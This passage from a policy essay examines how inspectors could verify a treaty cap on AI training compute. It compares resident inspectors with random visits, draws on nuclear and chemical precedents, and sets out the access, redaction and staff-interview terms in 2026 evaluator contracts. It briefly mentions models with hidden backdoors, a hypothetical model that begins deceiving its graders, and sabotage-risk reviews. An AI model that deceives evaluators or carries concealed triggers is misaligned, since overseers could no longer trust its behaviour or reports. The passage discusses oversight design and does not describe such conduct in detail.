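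Charnock and colleagues' argument for continuous assessment is persuasive for the risks they have in mind, which come from a company's own use of AI, because an evaluator looking for bad behaviour by agents doesn't know beforehand what it will look like or which record will contain it. The argument is weaker for a cap on computing power, because inspectors know what they are looking for and can check compliance from a sample if the logs are complete. Charnock and colleagues accept that continuous assessment may not be worthwhile where systems change slowly and periodic reviews give comparable assurance, though they expect such cases to be uncommon.

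A quarterly report would also be too slow for a treaty. If the first quarter began on day 1 of the reference run, the reports would be due around days 90 and 180. The overrun that started on day 120 would appear in the second report, on the day of public release. The inspectorate would need a separate duty to notify the other states within days.

A developer can also have periodic reviews of the whole company instead of waiting for a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looked at the agents inside four companies over a set period, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated. If reviews happen only when the developer agrees to them, it may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects good news, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A fixed calendar avoids this problem but gives staff time to tidy their documents. Reviews every three months would also happen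 only once or twice during the reference run.

### Resident inspectors in nuclear plants, banks and missile factories

Domestic regulators have long used resident inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear power plant, and that the federal bank regulator keeps examiners permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion. Anthropic compared METR's access with the banking system, according to UA.News. The comparison is fair for the desks and laptops, but a bank can't end a supervisor's stay, and examiners can draw on decades of settled practice.

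Resident inspectors have also worked on the territory of a rival state. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). The Americans watched every truck that left the gate to check that none carried a banned SS-20 missile.

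This is the best precedent for residents under an AI treaty between rivals, but the inspectors had an easier job. They only had to look for objects too big to hide in a car, all of which had to pass through the gate, and they didn't need to understand how the factory built its missiles. Residents at a training cluster could count chips in and out at the loading bay in much the same way. But a checkpoint could leave over the network in minutes, and the breach of the cap in the reference run would take place entirely inside the building. To detect the breach, residents would have to look at the job logs, which are closer to the secrets the host wants to keep.

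The IAEA adjusts its presence to the material. Its older model agreement, INFCIRC/153, allows 50 inspector-days of routine inspection a year for each reactor. For other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, it allows 30 × √E inspector-days a year, with a minimum allowance of 450. E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights material by its usefulness in a weapon. A plant that processed 900 kilograms of plutonium a year would have 900 inspector-days, enough for two inspectors on every day of the year. At some large reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA keeps inspectors on site continuously while the plant is running.

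An AI agreement could use a similar formula, with planned computing power in place of plutonium. Inspection effort would grow with the square root of computing power, so a cluster four times as large would get only twice the effort. That makes sense if much of the work, such as learning the layout and the logging system, doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips. Negotiators would have to test this assumption, since a larger cluster also gives the host more places to hide a job.

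New START relied entirely on visits. Each side could make 18 a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons. Missiles and bombers change slowly, and both countries could watch the bases by satellite between visits, so a few checks could confirm a much larger declaration. The same number of visits would be far less useful for inspecting AI training. If one host received all 18 in a year when it carried out a single reference run, about seven would take place during the 150 days of training. If it had three such runs going at once, each would get two or three visits. Relying only on travel is also risky. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them.

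Complementary access, which is selective by design, offers even less regular presence. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That averages about 2.3 per facility, or roughly one every 150 days, though the distribution is very uneven. An inspection on one random day in a 150-day period would catch a ten-day breach about 7% of the time if the breach left no trace. Long gaps are workable in nuclear inspection because much of the evidence lasts, and because cameras and seals monitor facilities between visits.

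### How far inspectorates rely on instruments

The same authors looked for patterns in a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, held at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. They found that institutions such as the IAEA use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. Their examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities of the International Monitoring System, which monitors for nuclear tests.

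The difference is large, but it is better evidence of what institutions can operate than of whether instruments catch more cheats. Bilateral treaties use inspectors from the other state 95% of the time, and most of these treaties were between countries with their own satellites. An institution that serves dozens of members has to provide its own instruments. A standing body can also spread the cost of a camera network over many years, which two states may not want to do for a treaty with an end date.

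Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an AI treaty organisation rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reports from the machines. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or a member asked, and routinely at the largest facilities. They also want an unusual pattern in computing to trigger a challenge inspection automatically. In their reading of the record, states don't request such inspections when a great power backs the suspect. An automatic trigger would spare states from having to make the accusation themselves, though the great power would presumably try to influence where the threshold was set.

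Most of these instruments would miss the breach in the reference run, because the cluster uses about the same amount of electricity within the cap as over it. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's computing from its electricity use, but warn that a coarse measurement may reveal only large violations. Inspectors would need an instrument that records what kind of job each chip is running, and they would have to trust it on the host's machine.

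### What the draft AI treaties ask for

Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of visit that need the host state's consent. Inspectors could visit data centres to measure their size and check compliance with any hardware rules, chip factories to count production, and developers' offices to interview staff and examine documents, training transcripts and possibly code. The three kinds of visit would probably need to happen at different frequencies. A data centre's size changes over months, so occasional visits are enough to check it, but a transcript or a running job can change several times between visits.

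*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the most demanding proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and have to approve and monitor any between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, which Scher and colleagues think robust verification probably requires. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that it could later permit more uses with fewer inspections.

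The low limit makes periodic visits almost useless. If each of the 20,000 chips in the reference run carried out 400 trillion operations a second, together they would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. A breach of that length would span two days, and inspectors who visited on six random days in 150 would catch it about 8% of the time. Given their aim, Scher and colleagues therefore have good reason to begin with resident inspectors. Under a more permissive agreement, such as one that capped reinforcement learning at several weeks' work on a large cluster, a serious breach would take longer and inspectors could be present less often.

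The two proposals that rely on monitoring differ mostly in timing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe a mature organisation in which instruments do most of the monitoring, while Scher and colleagues begin with people because the instruments on the chips are not ready. Chips that report their own activity would reduce the need for people, but Wasil and colleagues warn that some methods of this kind still need research and that nobody knows how well they would work in practice. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on human inspectors, but it could include a clause that reduces their number once both sides have tested the instruments, preferably on each other's clusters.

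### Objections to residents

The most obvious objection to resident inspectors is the cost to both sides, since the host has to provide space, equipment and supervision for the whole run. Random visits can be disruptive too. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer might have to pause or modify a large training run to accommodate an unannounced review. A resident who already has a badge, a desk and a laptop doesn't cause that interruption.

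People who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to see things as the staff do. They may soften a finding to keep relations friendly or because they hope for a job. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and having non-embedded colleagues periodically check the findings. They also recommend a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

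Rotating inspectors is worthwhile, but new inspectors need time to learn the system, and that takes up a large part of a 150-day run. If a team of six replaced one member a month, nobody would stay longer than six months and five of the six would always know the site. It would be simpler to keep the team together for one run and change most of it before the next. Familiarity is probably less of a danger under a treaty than under the voluntary contracts, since an inspector from a rival state has little prospect of a career with the host.

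Leakage is the more serious objection under a treaty. CNA reports that companies already worry that on-site evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. During the monitoring review at OpenAI, staff accompanied both researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. Such measures protect files fairly well, but they do much less about what inspectors overhear during a five-month stay. Rotation makes this worse because more people see the inside of the laboratory. The INF teams offer a partial answer, since resident inspectors can live next to a sensitive site for years without learning much about it if the agreement confines them to the gate or to one room and gives them a narrow question to answer.

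A host can also learn the habits of its residents. It sees when they sleep, which terminals they use and, if it logs their activity for security, which records they open. A cheating host could plan around these habits. Random visits by people from outside the team would make such planning harder, and the visitors could notice things the residents no longer do.

For a cap on reinforcement learning, a reasonable compromise would be to keep two or three resident inspectors at the cluster through the 60 days of post-training, confined to a room where they can see the job logs and power readings. Each week they would pick one past day at random and examine it in full. Throughout the 150-day run, a random draw each morning would decide whether other inspectors visit that day to check the machines against the logs. If the host used four data centres and the residents stayed at one, only visiting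 inspectors would cover the other three, so the agreement should let the inspectorate choose where its residents sit and move them during the run.

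## What inspectors may examine, what the host may withhold and what may be published

Coverage determines which activities inspectors may examine, and depth of access determines how much of each activity they may see. Two agreements could both cover the whole reference run and still differ greatly in depth. Under one, inspectors could only send questions to the model and read its answers. Under the other, they could also read the training code, data, job logs and staff messages. Inspectors under either agreement could find out whether the model gives dangerous advice, but only those with the logs could add up the chip-hours, which even resident inspectors would need to do to check a cap on reinforcement learning.

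Permission to see a record is also different from permission to keep or publish it. An inspector might be allowed to read a log on the host's screen but not copy it, or to take a copy home but not publish any of it. A host that would never let a file leave the building may be willing to show it there, so negotiators who treat access as a single yes-or-no question will probably get less than they could.

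### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. It grades access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed separately, then combines the grades.

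| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "black-box" | Send inputs and read outputs, including the model's raw reasoning; test checkpoints and versions without safety training; switch off filters | Topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; details of its safety measures | At least 20 working days |
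| 2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model on the evaluator's data and see the probabilities behind each output | Also how the company ran its tests, and the settings it uses to run the model | At least 20 working days |
| 3, "white-box" | Also see and change the model's internal calculations | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and rules on which employees can use the system | More than 20 working days |

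Evaluators with deeper access to a model miss less. Nobody can try every input, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model may bring out an ability that it doesn't normally show. But deeper access also exposes more of the company's secrets. Someone who sees the output probabilities can work out parts of the model's design, as Carlini and others showed in 2024 with a model in commercial use.

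Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording which files they open. They consider level 2 clearly feasible for frontier companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities and are poorly suited to checking a cap on computing power. Even level 3 doesn't list job logs, training code or staff messages, so an inspector with that access could learn a great deal about what the model can do and still be unable to tell whether the host had exceeded the cap. Reliable job logs alone could settle that question, and they would reveal very little about the model.

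An accident investigation needs another combination of access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or rebuild the environment, and interview staff. It would therefore be better for a treaty to list the records needed for each question than to grant one level of access.

### What a state may shield under Article 7

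Under Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access to stop the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements at the site, or to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA and the state must then agree on arrangements that still let inspectors give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and resolve any question that prompted the visit. For example, a factory could cover a machine with a sheet while inspectors swabbed the floor beside it.

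The article doesn't specify who decides whether the arrangements leave inspectors with enough access. In practice, the IAEA's main leverage is its ability to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for managed access. During a challenge inspection the host may, for example, remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computer systems. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can manage without the computers because they can still take samples. At a training cluster, logging off the computers would hide almost everything the inspectors came to see, so negotiators can't copy this list. The convention also mentions letting inspectors choose some of the buildings at random, and random selection would work well for logs and checkpoints.

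Article 7 lets a state say in its declaration where it may want managed access. An AI agreement could require this. When the host declared the reference run, it would list the kinds of record it considered sensitive and propose a way to check each one. On day 125 it could still object to showing a log, but if the list did not cover that log, the host would have to explain why it had become sensitive only after inspectors asked for it.

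### Secrecy after the inspectors leave

Article 15 requires the IAEA to protect the commercial, technological and industrial secrets it learns. The agency's rules must cover how staff handle confidential information, the terms of their employment and what happens after a suspected leak. The older model agreement, INFCIRC/153, is stricter about publication than any of the AI contracts of 2026. Under that agreement, the IAEA may give specific findings to its Board and to staff who need them. It may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to publish them and the states concerned agree.

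Findings from nuclear inspections are mainly for the other states. The AI contracts were written largely to inform the public, so their most disputed clauses concern publication. An AI treaty would need separate rules for what the inspectorate keeps, what it tells the other members and what it publishes. A rival government should probably receive the finding and the figures that support it, but not the log.

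Domestic law can narrow access further. The US statute that implements the Additional Protocol excludes the following from inspection unless the protocol requires access to them: financial data (other than production data), sales and marketing data (other than shipment data), and data on prices, personnel, patents, research, and compliance with environmental or workplace safety rules.

Most of these exclusions would do little harm in an AI agreement, but "research data" could cover nearly every file in a frontier laboratory, including the records of a reinforcement learning run. A company lawyer could plausibly argue for withholding them. The treaty should therefore name job logs, checkpoints and their fingerprints as records the host must show, so that a domestic law with the American wording would not exclude them.

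### What the contracts of 2026 let companies keep back

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR had access to the final checkpoint, a version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's account before publication, and METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the account.

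METR and Redwood Research's pilot at OpenAI that summer went much deeper. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the two escorted researchers could talk to some technical staff and could read internal code and documentation on company devices that stayed on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

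Anthropic gave METR stronger publication rights in October. The company can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. UA.News lists these as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can describe a redaction in public and dispute it without revealing the redacted content.

Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI lets OpenAI withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports with its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and thezvi quotes terms that let Apollo explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

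| Arrangement | What evaluators see | What the company can keep back or cut | What evaluators can say about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI must approve the whole post | METR disclosed the approval rule |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents, some staff | Sensitive information; the full report is private | They can't independently disclose redactions |
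| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | METR can describe and dispute redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims | Material withheld for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Apollo can explain how gaps affect its conclusions |

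METR's terms at Anthropic are the best starting point for a treaty because they name the protected categories in advance, but two of the categories would cause trouble. Researchers commonly estimate the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training as

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces it processes. If the architecture is off limits, inspectors may not learn N. They could still check a cap in chip-hours, but they would lose a useful check on a cap expressed in operations.

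Legal privilege is the other difficulty, because a host that expected an investigation could send its internal reviews through its lawyers and then claim that they were confidential. A treaty could limit this by providing that privilege never applies to machine-generated records, such as job logs.

Apollo's terms have a different weakness, which is that a company could cite intellectual property to withhold a damaging file. Such files often do contain intellectual property, and only the company knows its real reason for withholding them. The promise not to hide unfavourable material is still worth having, because an employee who knew the real reason would also know that the company was breaking its word. "Technical infeasibility" is a more dangerous ground for withholding in a treaty, since a host could make access infeasible by never building the tool that extracts the record. The inspectors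 and the host should test the extraction before the run begins.

### What "employee-like access" would include

Anthropic uses the phrase for evaluators who can observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. UA.News reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

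Terms that promise inspectors the same access as an employee need to specify which employee, because an ordinary employee of a large company can't open every file. In a proposal quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR describes access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee "studying similar questions". Anthropic compares METR's access with that of its own risk assessment teams. Either definition gives the evaluator a standard to cite when the company refuses a request.

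OpenAI's contracts fall short of this. thezvi notes that the assessors have no access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

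During his last week at OpenAI, safety researcher Mikita Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

According to ITPro, OpenAI says its assessors have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI says it developed the arrangements with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality while protecting the independence of the assessments. It calls the arrangements a first phase.

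This is a reasonable defence of a pilot. The assessors have access to much more than an interface, and all four agreed to the terms. But "some of the same resources" is less than employee-like access. Staff can follow a lead from a log to a message to a file that nobody thought to list, whereas an assessor with a list of approved material has to negotiate for anything that isn't on it.

Access under a treaty can be open by default, so that inspectors may see anything the agreement does not exclude, or closed by default, so that they may see only what it includes. METR's terms at Anthropic are close to the first kind, and OpenAI's contracts are closer to the second. Two rival states would almost certainly choose closed access for most of a laboratory, but they could still make computing records open by default. This would cover every log of what the chips did, including kinds of log the negotiators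 had not heard of when they drafted the agreement.

### Redactions and selective summaries

Readers of a redacted report can't know whether the missing passages matter, but an evaluator who has seen the full version can tell them. For example, METR's report on AI agents inside four companies, published in May, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

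Evaluators can also review the redactions a company makes in its own report. Anthropic let METR (2026) read the unredacted report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR then assessed the redactions, including what kind of material they removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

A company can leave out evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report. The chapter relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey but only summarised them. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate.

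*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how much a summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but gave readers a different impression from the private version.

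The agreement should also let inspectors say whether the host's public account fairly represents the private evidence, because a clause about blacked-out passages would not cover this case. The host would give up very little secrecy, since a verdict of "fair" or "misleading" reveals hardly any detail.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants the evidence itself to be public. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders to audit companies' claims about it in the usual sense. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment tests. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement, and other researchers can't correct that judgement or build standards from it unless they see the evidence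 behind it.

The argument is convincing for rules about how models behave. It matters less for a cap on chip-hours, because other states can accept a total if they trust the method and the people who did the counting. Secrecy is also easier to defend on some subjects, such as a model's knowledge of pathogens, where details could help an attacker. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. But it should at least be free to say so if Anthropic refuses permission.

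Publication rights also depend on bargaining. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. A treaty inspectorate can't turn down an inspection over bad terms, as an evaluator in a voluntary scheme can, so its publication rights need to be written into the treaty.

Delay can weaken a finding as much as redaction can. METR and Redwood finished their pilot on 11 August and described it publicly on 22 October, 72 days later. If inspectors in the reference run finished on day 125 and took as long to publish, their account would appear on day 197, 17 days after the model's release. A treaty could give the host five days to propose redactions. The inspectorate would then send its finding to the other members, with any disputed passages removed and marked.

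### What follows a refusal

When a state refuses the IAEA access, the Director General can report the refusal to the Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to act without delay, even while the state and the IAEA dispute what the agreement requires. If the state still refuses, the Board can find it in non-compliance and report it to the United Nations Security Council.

Settling a dispute over access can take a long time. In January 2020 the IAEA asked for access to two undeclared places in Iran, which was then applying its Additional Protocol provisionally. Iran refused, and in June the IAEA's Board called on it to cooperate. Inspectors took their first samples in late August, about seven months after the request, and still found traces of processed uranium. The reference run takes only six months, and deleted logs leave no such traces. The Security Council could also do little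 about the two states that matter most, the United States and China, because each can veto its resolutions.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request for access must give reasons and a deadline. Under Article 101, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

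That is a large fine for withholding a file, but a developer might pay it to protect a lead worth more than the fine. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so the Commission would probably struggle to use Article 92 on day 125 of the reference run, 55 days before the public release.

Public disclosure is the fastest response to denied access, because an evaluator can announce that the company refused without needing a court or a vote. In a later version of the Reuters story about METR's access, carried by NDTV, METR promises that its report on Anthropic will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work. Disclosure puts real pressure on a company that invited evaluators to gain public trust, but a state with a strategic reason to cheat would probably tolerate some bad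 publicity.

### A host that withholds one log

Suppose the treaty caps reinforcement learning at 20 million chip-hours. By day 135, the host of the reference run has declared 17 million. Inspectors can't tell from the power readings what the 20,000 chips did between day 120 and day 130, when they supplied 4.8 million chip-hours (20,000 × 24 × 10). The host says it was serving customers. The job log would show whether that is true, but the host refuses to share it because it contains trade secrets.

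METR's terms at Anthropic would let the inspectors read the log with any customer names and architectural details removed. Apollo's terms would let the host withhold the log as intellectual property, and the inspectors would list the question as one they could not assess. The summer pilot's terms could leave the public unaware that anything was missing. Article 7 is the most demanding in principle, because the host's arrangements must still allow the inspectors to resolve the question. But if the host insisted that a short written statement was enough, the dispute would go to the Board.

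The log may contain secrets, as the host claims, but inspectors need only part of it. The agreement should therefore specify which fields inspectors may examine and which the host may withhold.

| Field in the log | Do inspectors need it for the cap? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Start time, end time and number of chips | Yes | The size of the job |
| Type of job | Yes | How the host divides its computing |
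| Fingerprint of the starting checkpoint | Yes, to link the job to the run | Nothing useful about the contents |
| Training settings | No | Training methods |
| Customer and project names | No | Business relationships and plans |

The host labels each job itself, so it could label reinforcement learning "customer service". To check the labels, inspectors would have to open some jobs in full, on the host's machine. If the log held 400 jobs of similar size and the host had mislabelled 20 of them, inspectors who opened 20 at random would find at least one false label about 65% of the time. They would need to open 43 to reach 90%. Opening that many would expose about a ninth of the host's jobs. A neutral expert could read them in place of inspectors from a rival state.

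An honest host has much less reason to refuse to show a partial log than a complete one, so refusing a partial log is stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose that one host in ten is cheating and that every cheat refuses to show either log. If a fifth of honest hosts also refuse to show a complete log, the probability that a refusing host is cheating is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. If only 2% of honest hosts refuse to show a partial log, the probability rises to about 85%. These percentages are invented, but any drop in honest refusals would raise the probability.

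The agreement could then require the inspectorate to automatically count every unexplained chip-hour as reinforcement learning if the host refused the partial log and offered no equivalent proof within three days. That would raise the total from 17 million to 21.8 million, which is over the cap. An honest host could avoid this by showing a few columns of the log, and hiding the log would not help a host that had cheated.

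Hosts would rightly object that a hostile inspectorate could use this rule to extract secrets by repeatedly requesting records it knew the host couldn't show. That is a good reason to apply the rule only to records of computing and to let the host choose among methods of proof that both sides have already tested. The rule also has to cover logs that the host says it has lost. Hardware does fail, but if ten days of logs disappeared together while every other day's survived, the inspectorate should count the chip-hours from those ten days too.

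## Rights to interview staff

An interview right lets inspectors question the engineers who were on duty, who may remember what the chips were doing even if the job logs are missing. How much inspectors learn depends on who selects the interviewee, whether the employer attends, whether the interviewee may refuse, how inspectors may use the answers, and what protects the interviewee afterwards. If the only term is that inspectors "may speak with staff", the host can send its best-prepared manager, have a lawyer sit in, and dismiss any engineer who talks more freely.

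A briefing arranged by the host doesn't count as an interview here, because the host picks both the speaker and the subject. Inspectors still need briefings to learn things like how the logging system works. Employees may also report problems without being asked, but inspectors can't plan around such reports because they depend on an employee's willingness to come forward. In an interview, the inspectors start the conversation, so the employee can truthfully tell a manager that they only answered questions.

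### Nuclear, chemical and Iraqi precedents

Article 6 of the Model Additional Protocol does not list interviews, but it allows "other objective measures". At most locations, these measures need the Board's approval and proof that they are technically feasible, which seems to describe instruments more than interviews. Inspectors can question their escorts, but the article does not require the state to produce a particular engineer.

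In Iran, the IAEA could ask for access to individuals, procurement papers and certain military workshops, but could not insist on it. In September 2005, after two and a half years of investigation, its Director General reported that Iran's past concealment called for openness beyond the formal requirements of the safeguards agreement and the protocol, including this access.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview any staff at the facility to establish relevant facts, but only with representatives of the host state present. The host can object that a question is irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team disagrees, the team puts the question in writing and the state replies. Inspectors may record any refusal in their report. This procedure lets the state answer disputed questions in place of the employee, when the employee's own answer matters most.

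Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002 required Iraq to give inspectors private access to anyone they wished to interview. Inspectors could choose the location, exclude Iraqi observers, and take interviewees and their families abroad. Iraq also had to supply the names of current and former weapons staff, so that inspectors would know whom to ask for.

Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that ten of the 38 people his team had asked for private interviews had accepted. He said that conditions free of undue influence were hard to achieve inside the country and planned to request interviews abroad, but the war began 13 days later.

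Two powerful states negotiating over AI would be much more likely to accept the chemical rule than the Iraqi one, which the Security Council imposed on a defeated country under threat of force. But they could easily adopt the Iraqi rule's duty to supply names. A host could give the inspectorate a list of everyone who works on a covered run, with job titles, and update it monthly.

### What staff know

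Logs may leave out many of the reasons for a training decision. A log can show that engineers stopped a job on day 118 and restarted it from the day 112 checkpoint, but it may not show that they did this because the model had begun to deceive its graders, or that two of them argued for stopping the run altogether.

Staff can also point out what inspectors have missed. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio carried the interview). For example, an inspector who doesn't know about a second cluster rented under another name can't request its records, but an engineer who has used the cluster could quickly mention it.

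The choice of who selects the interviewees has a large effect on the odds. Suppose that 60 people work on post-training in the reference run and three of them know that the host exceeded the cap. If inspectors draw 12 names at random, the chance that they meet at least one of the three is

1 − (48 × 47 × 46) / (60 × 59 × 58),

or about 49%. With 24 names it is 79%. Meeting such a person is only part of the problem, and if each of the three would tell the truth half the time, the chance that inspectors learn of the breach from 12 interviews falls to about 27%. If the host picks the 12, it can bring the chance to zero.

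Interviews matter less for a cap on computing than for rules about behaviour, because logs record the chip-hours a job used more reliably than engineers can recall them. Under a treaty that sets such a cap, interviews would mainly help inspectors decide which logs to read and whether to believe the labels.

### Coaching, leaks and pressure

A host can rehearse its staff before an interview, and most company lawyers would probably advise it to. Inspectors can partly counter this by questioning people separately about details that can be checked, such as which job was running on a particular night and who was on call. Staff will have rehearsed the questions the host expected, so small practical questions are more likely to expose a false story. Coaching staff to hide a breach also tells more people about it, and any of them may later talk. Still, an answer that nobody can check is weak evidence,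 and an agreement shouldn't let inspectors declare a breach based on one alone.

Leaks are harder to prevent in interviews than in log inspections, because a host can remove columns from a log before showing it but can't retract what an engineer has said. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, measures under discussion in October to prevent leaks by embedded evaluators included having company employees observe them at work and barring them from working at two laboratories at the same time. Inspectors would lose little from the second measure, but an observer at an interview would protect the host's secrets by preventing the employee from speaking in confidence.

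An agreement could also limit leaks by confining interviews to a few subjects, such as the size, timing and purpose of jobs, and by telling staff in writing that they need not disclose training settings or algorithms. In the most sensitive cases, a neutral expert could hold the interview and pass on only the answer to the treaty question. Hosts would rightly object that an engineer can't always tell which remark is valuable to a competitor, so some leakage is unavoidable if interviews are held.

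Staff can come under pressure from both sides. An engineer who talks may lose their job or, in some countries, face prosecution, while a foreign inspector might try to recruit them as a source for an intelligence service. Employees who never agreed to these terms should be free to refuse an interview. But a host can quietly discourage everyone from talking and then report that they all chose to stay silent. To prevent this, the agreement could require selected employees to attend but let them decline to speak, in a room the host doesn't control and can't record. The host would then know who attended but not who talked. Employees could also bring a lawyer of their own choice, provided the host isn't paying for the lawyer.

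### What the 2026 contracts allow

OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo Research may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. This rule covers the staff most likely to have something unwelcome to say, since OpenAI did not choose them and they contacted the assessors themselves.

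The terms that thezvi quotes also bar Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

An attestation rule lets a company correct errors before they appear in a public report, which is a fair aim because employees can be wrong or can describe a system that colleagues have since replaced. But a request for attestation can also expose the source. If only two people knew about a fault, OpenAI's managers could easily work out who reported it. The rule is tolerable for public reports if evaluators can use what they hear to look for other evidence. A treaty should not apply it to what the inspectorate tells member states, because the host could then delay or weaken an accusation by declining to confirm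 it.

Access to staff differs among the four assessors. Von Arx said only two seemed to really be allowed to talk to employees. This is consistent with thezvi's account of the terms, in which Apollo and Transluce are promised "researchers who can provide context" but no staff are mentioned for METR. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by ITPro, includes discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needs.

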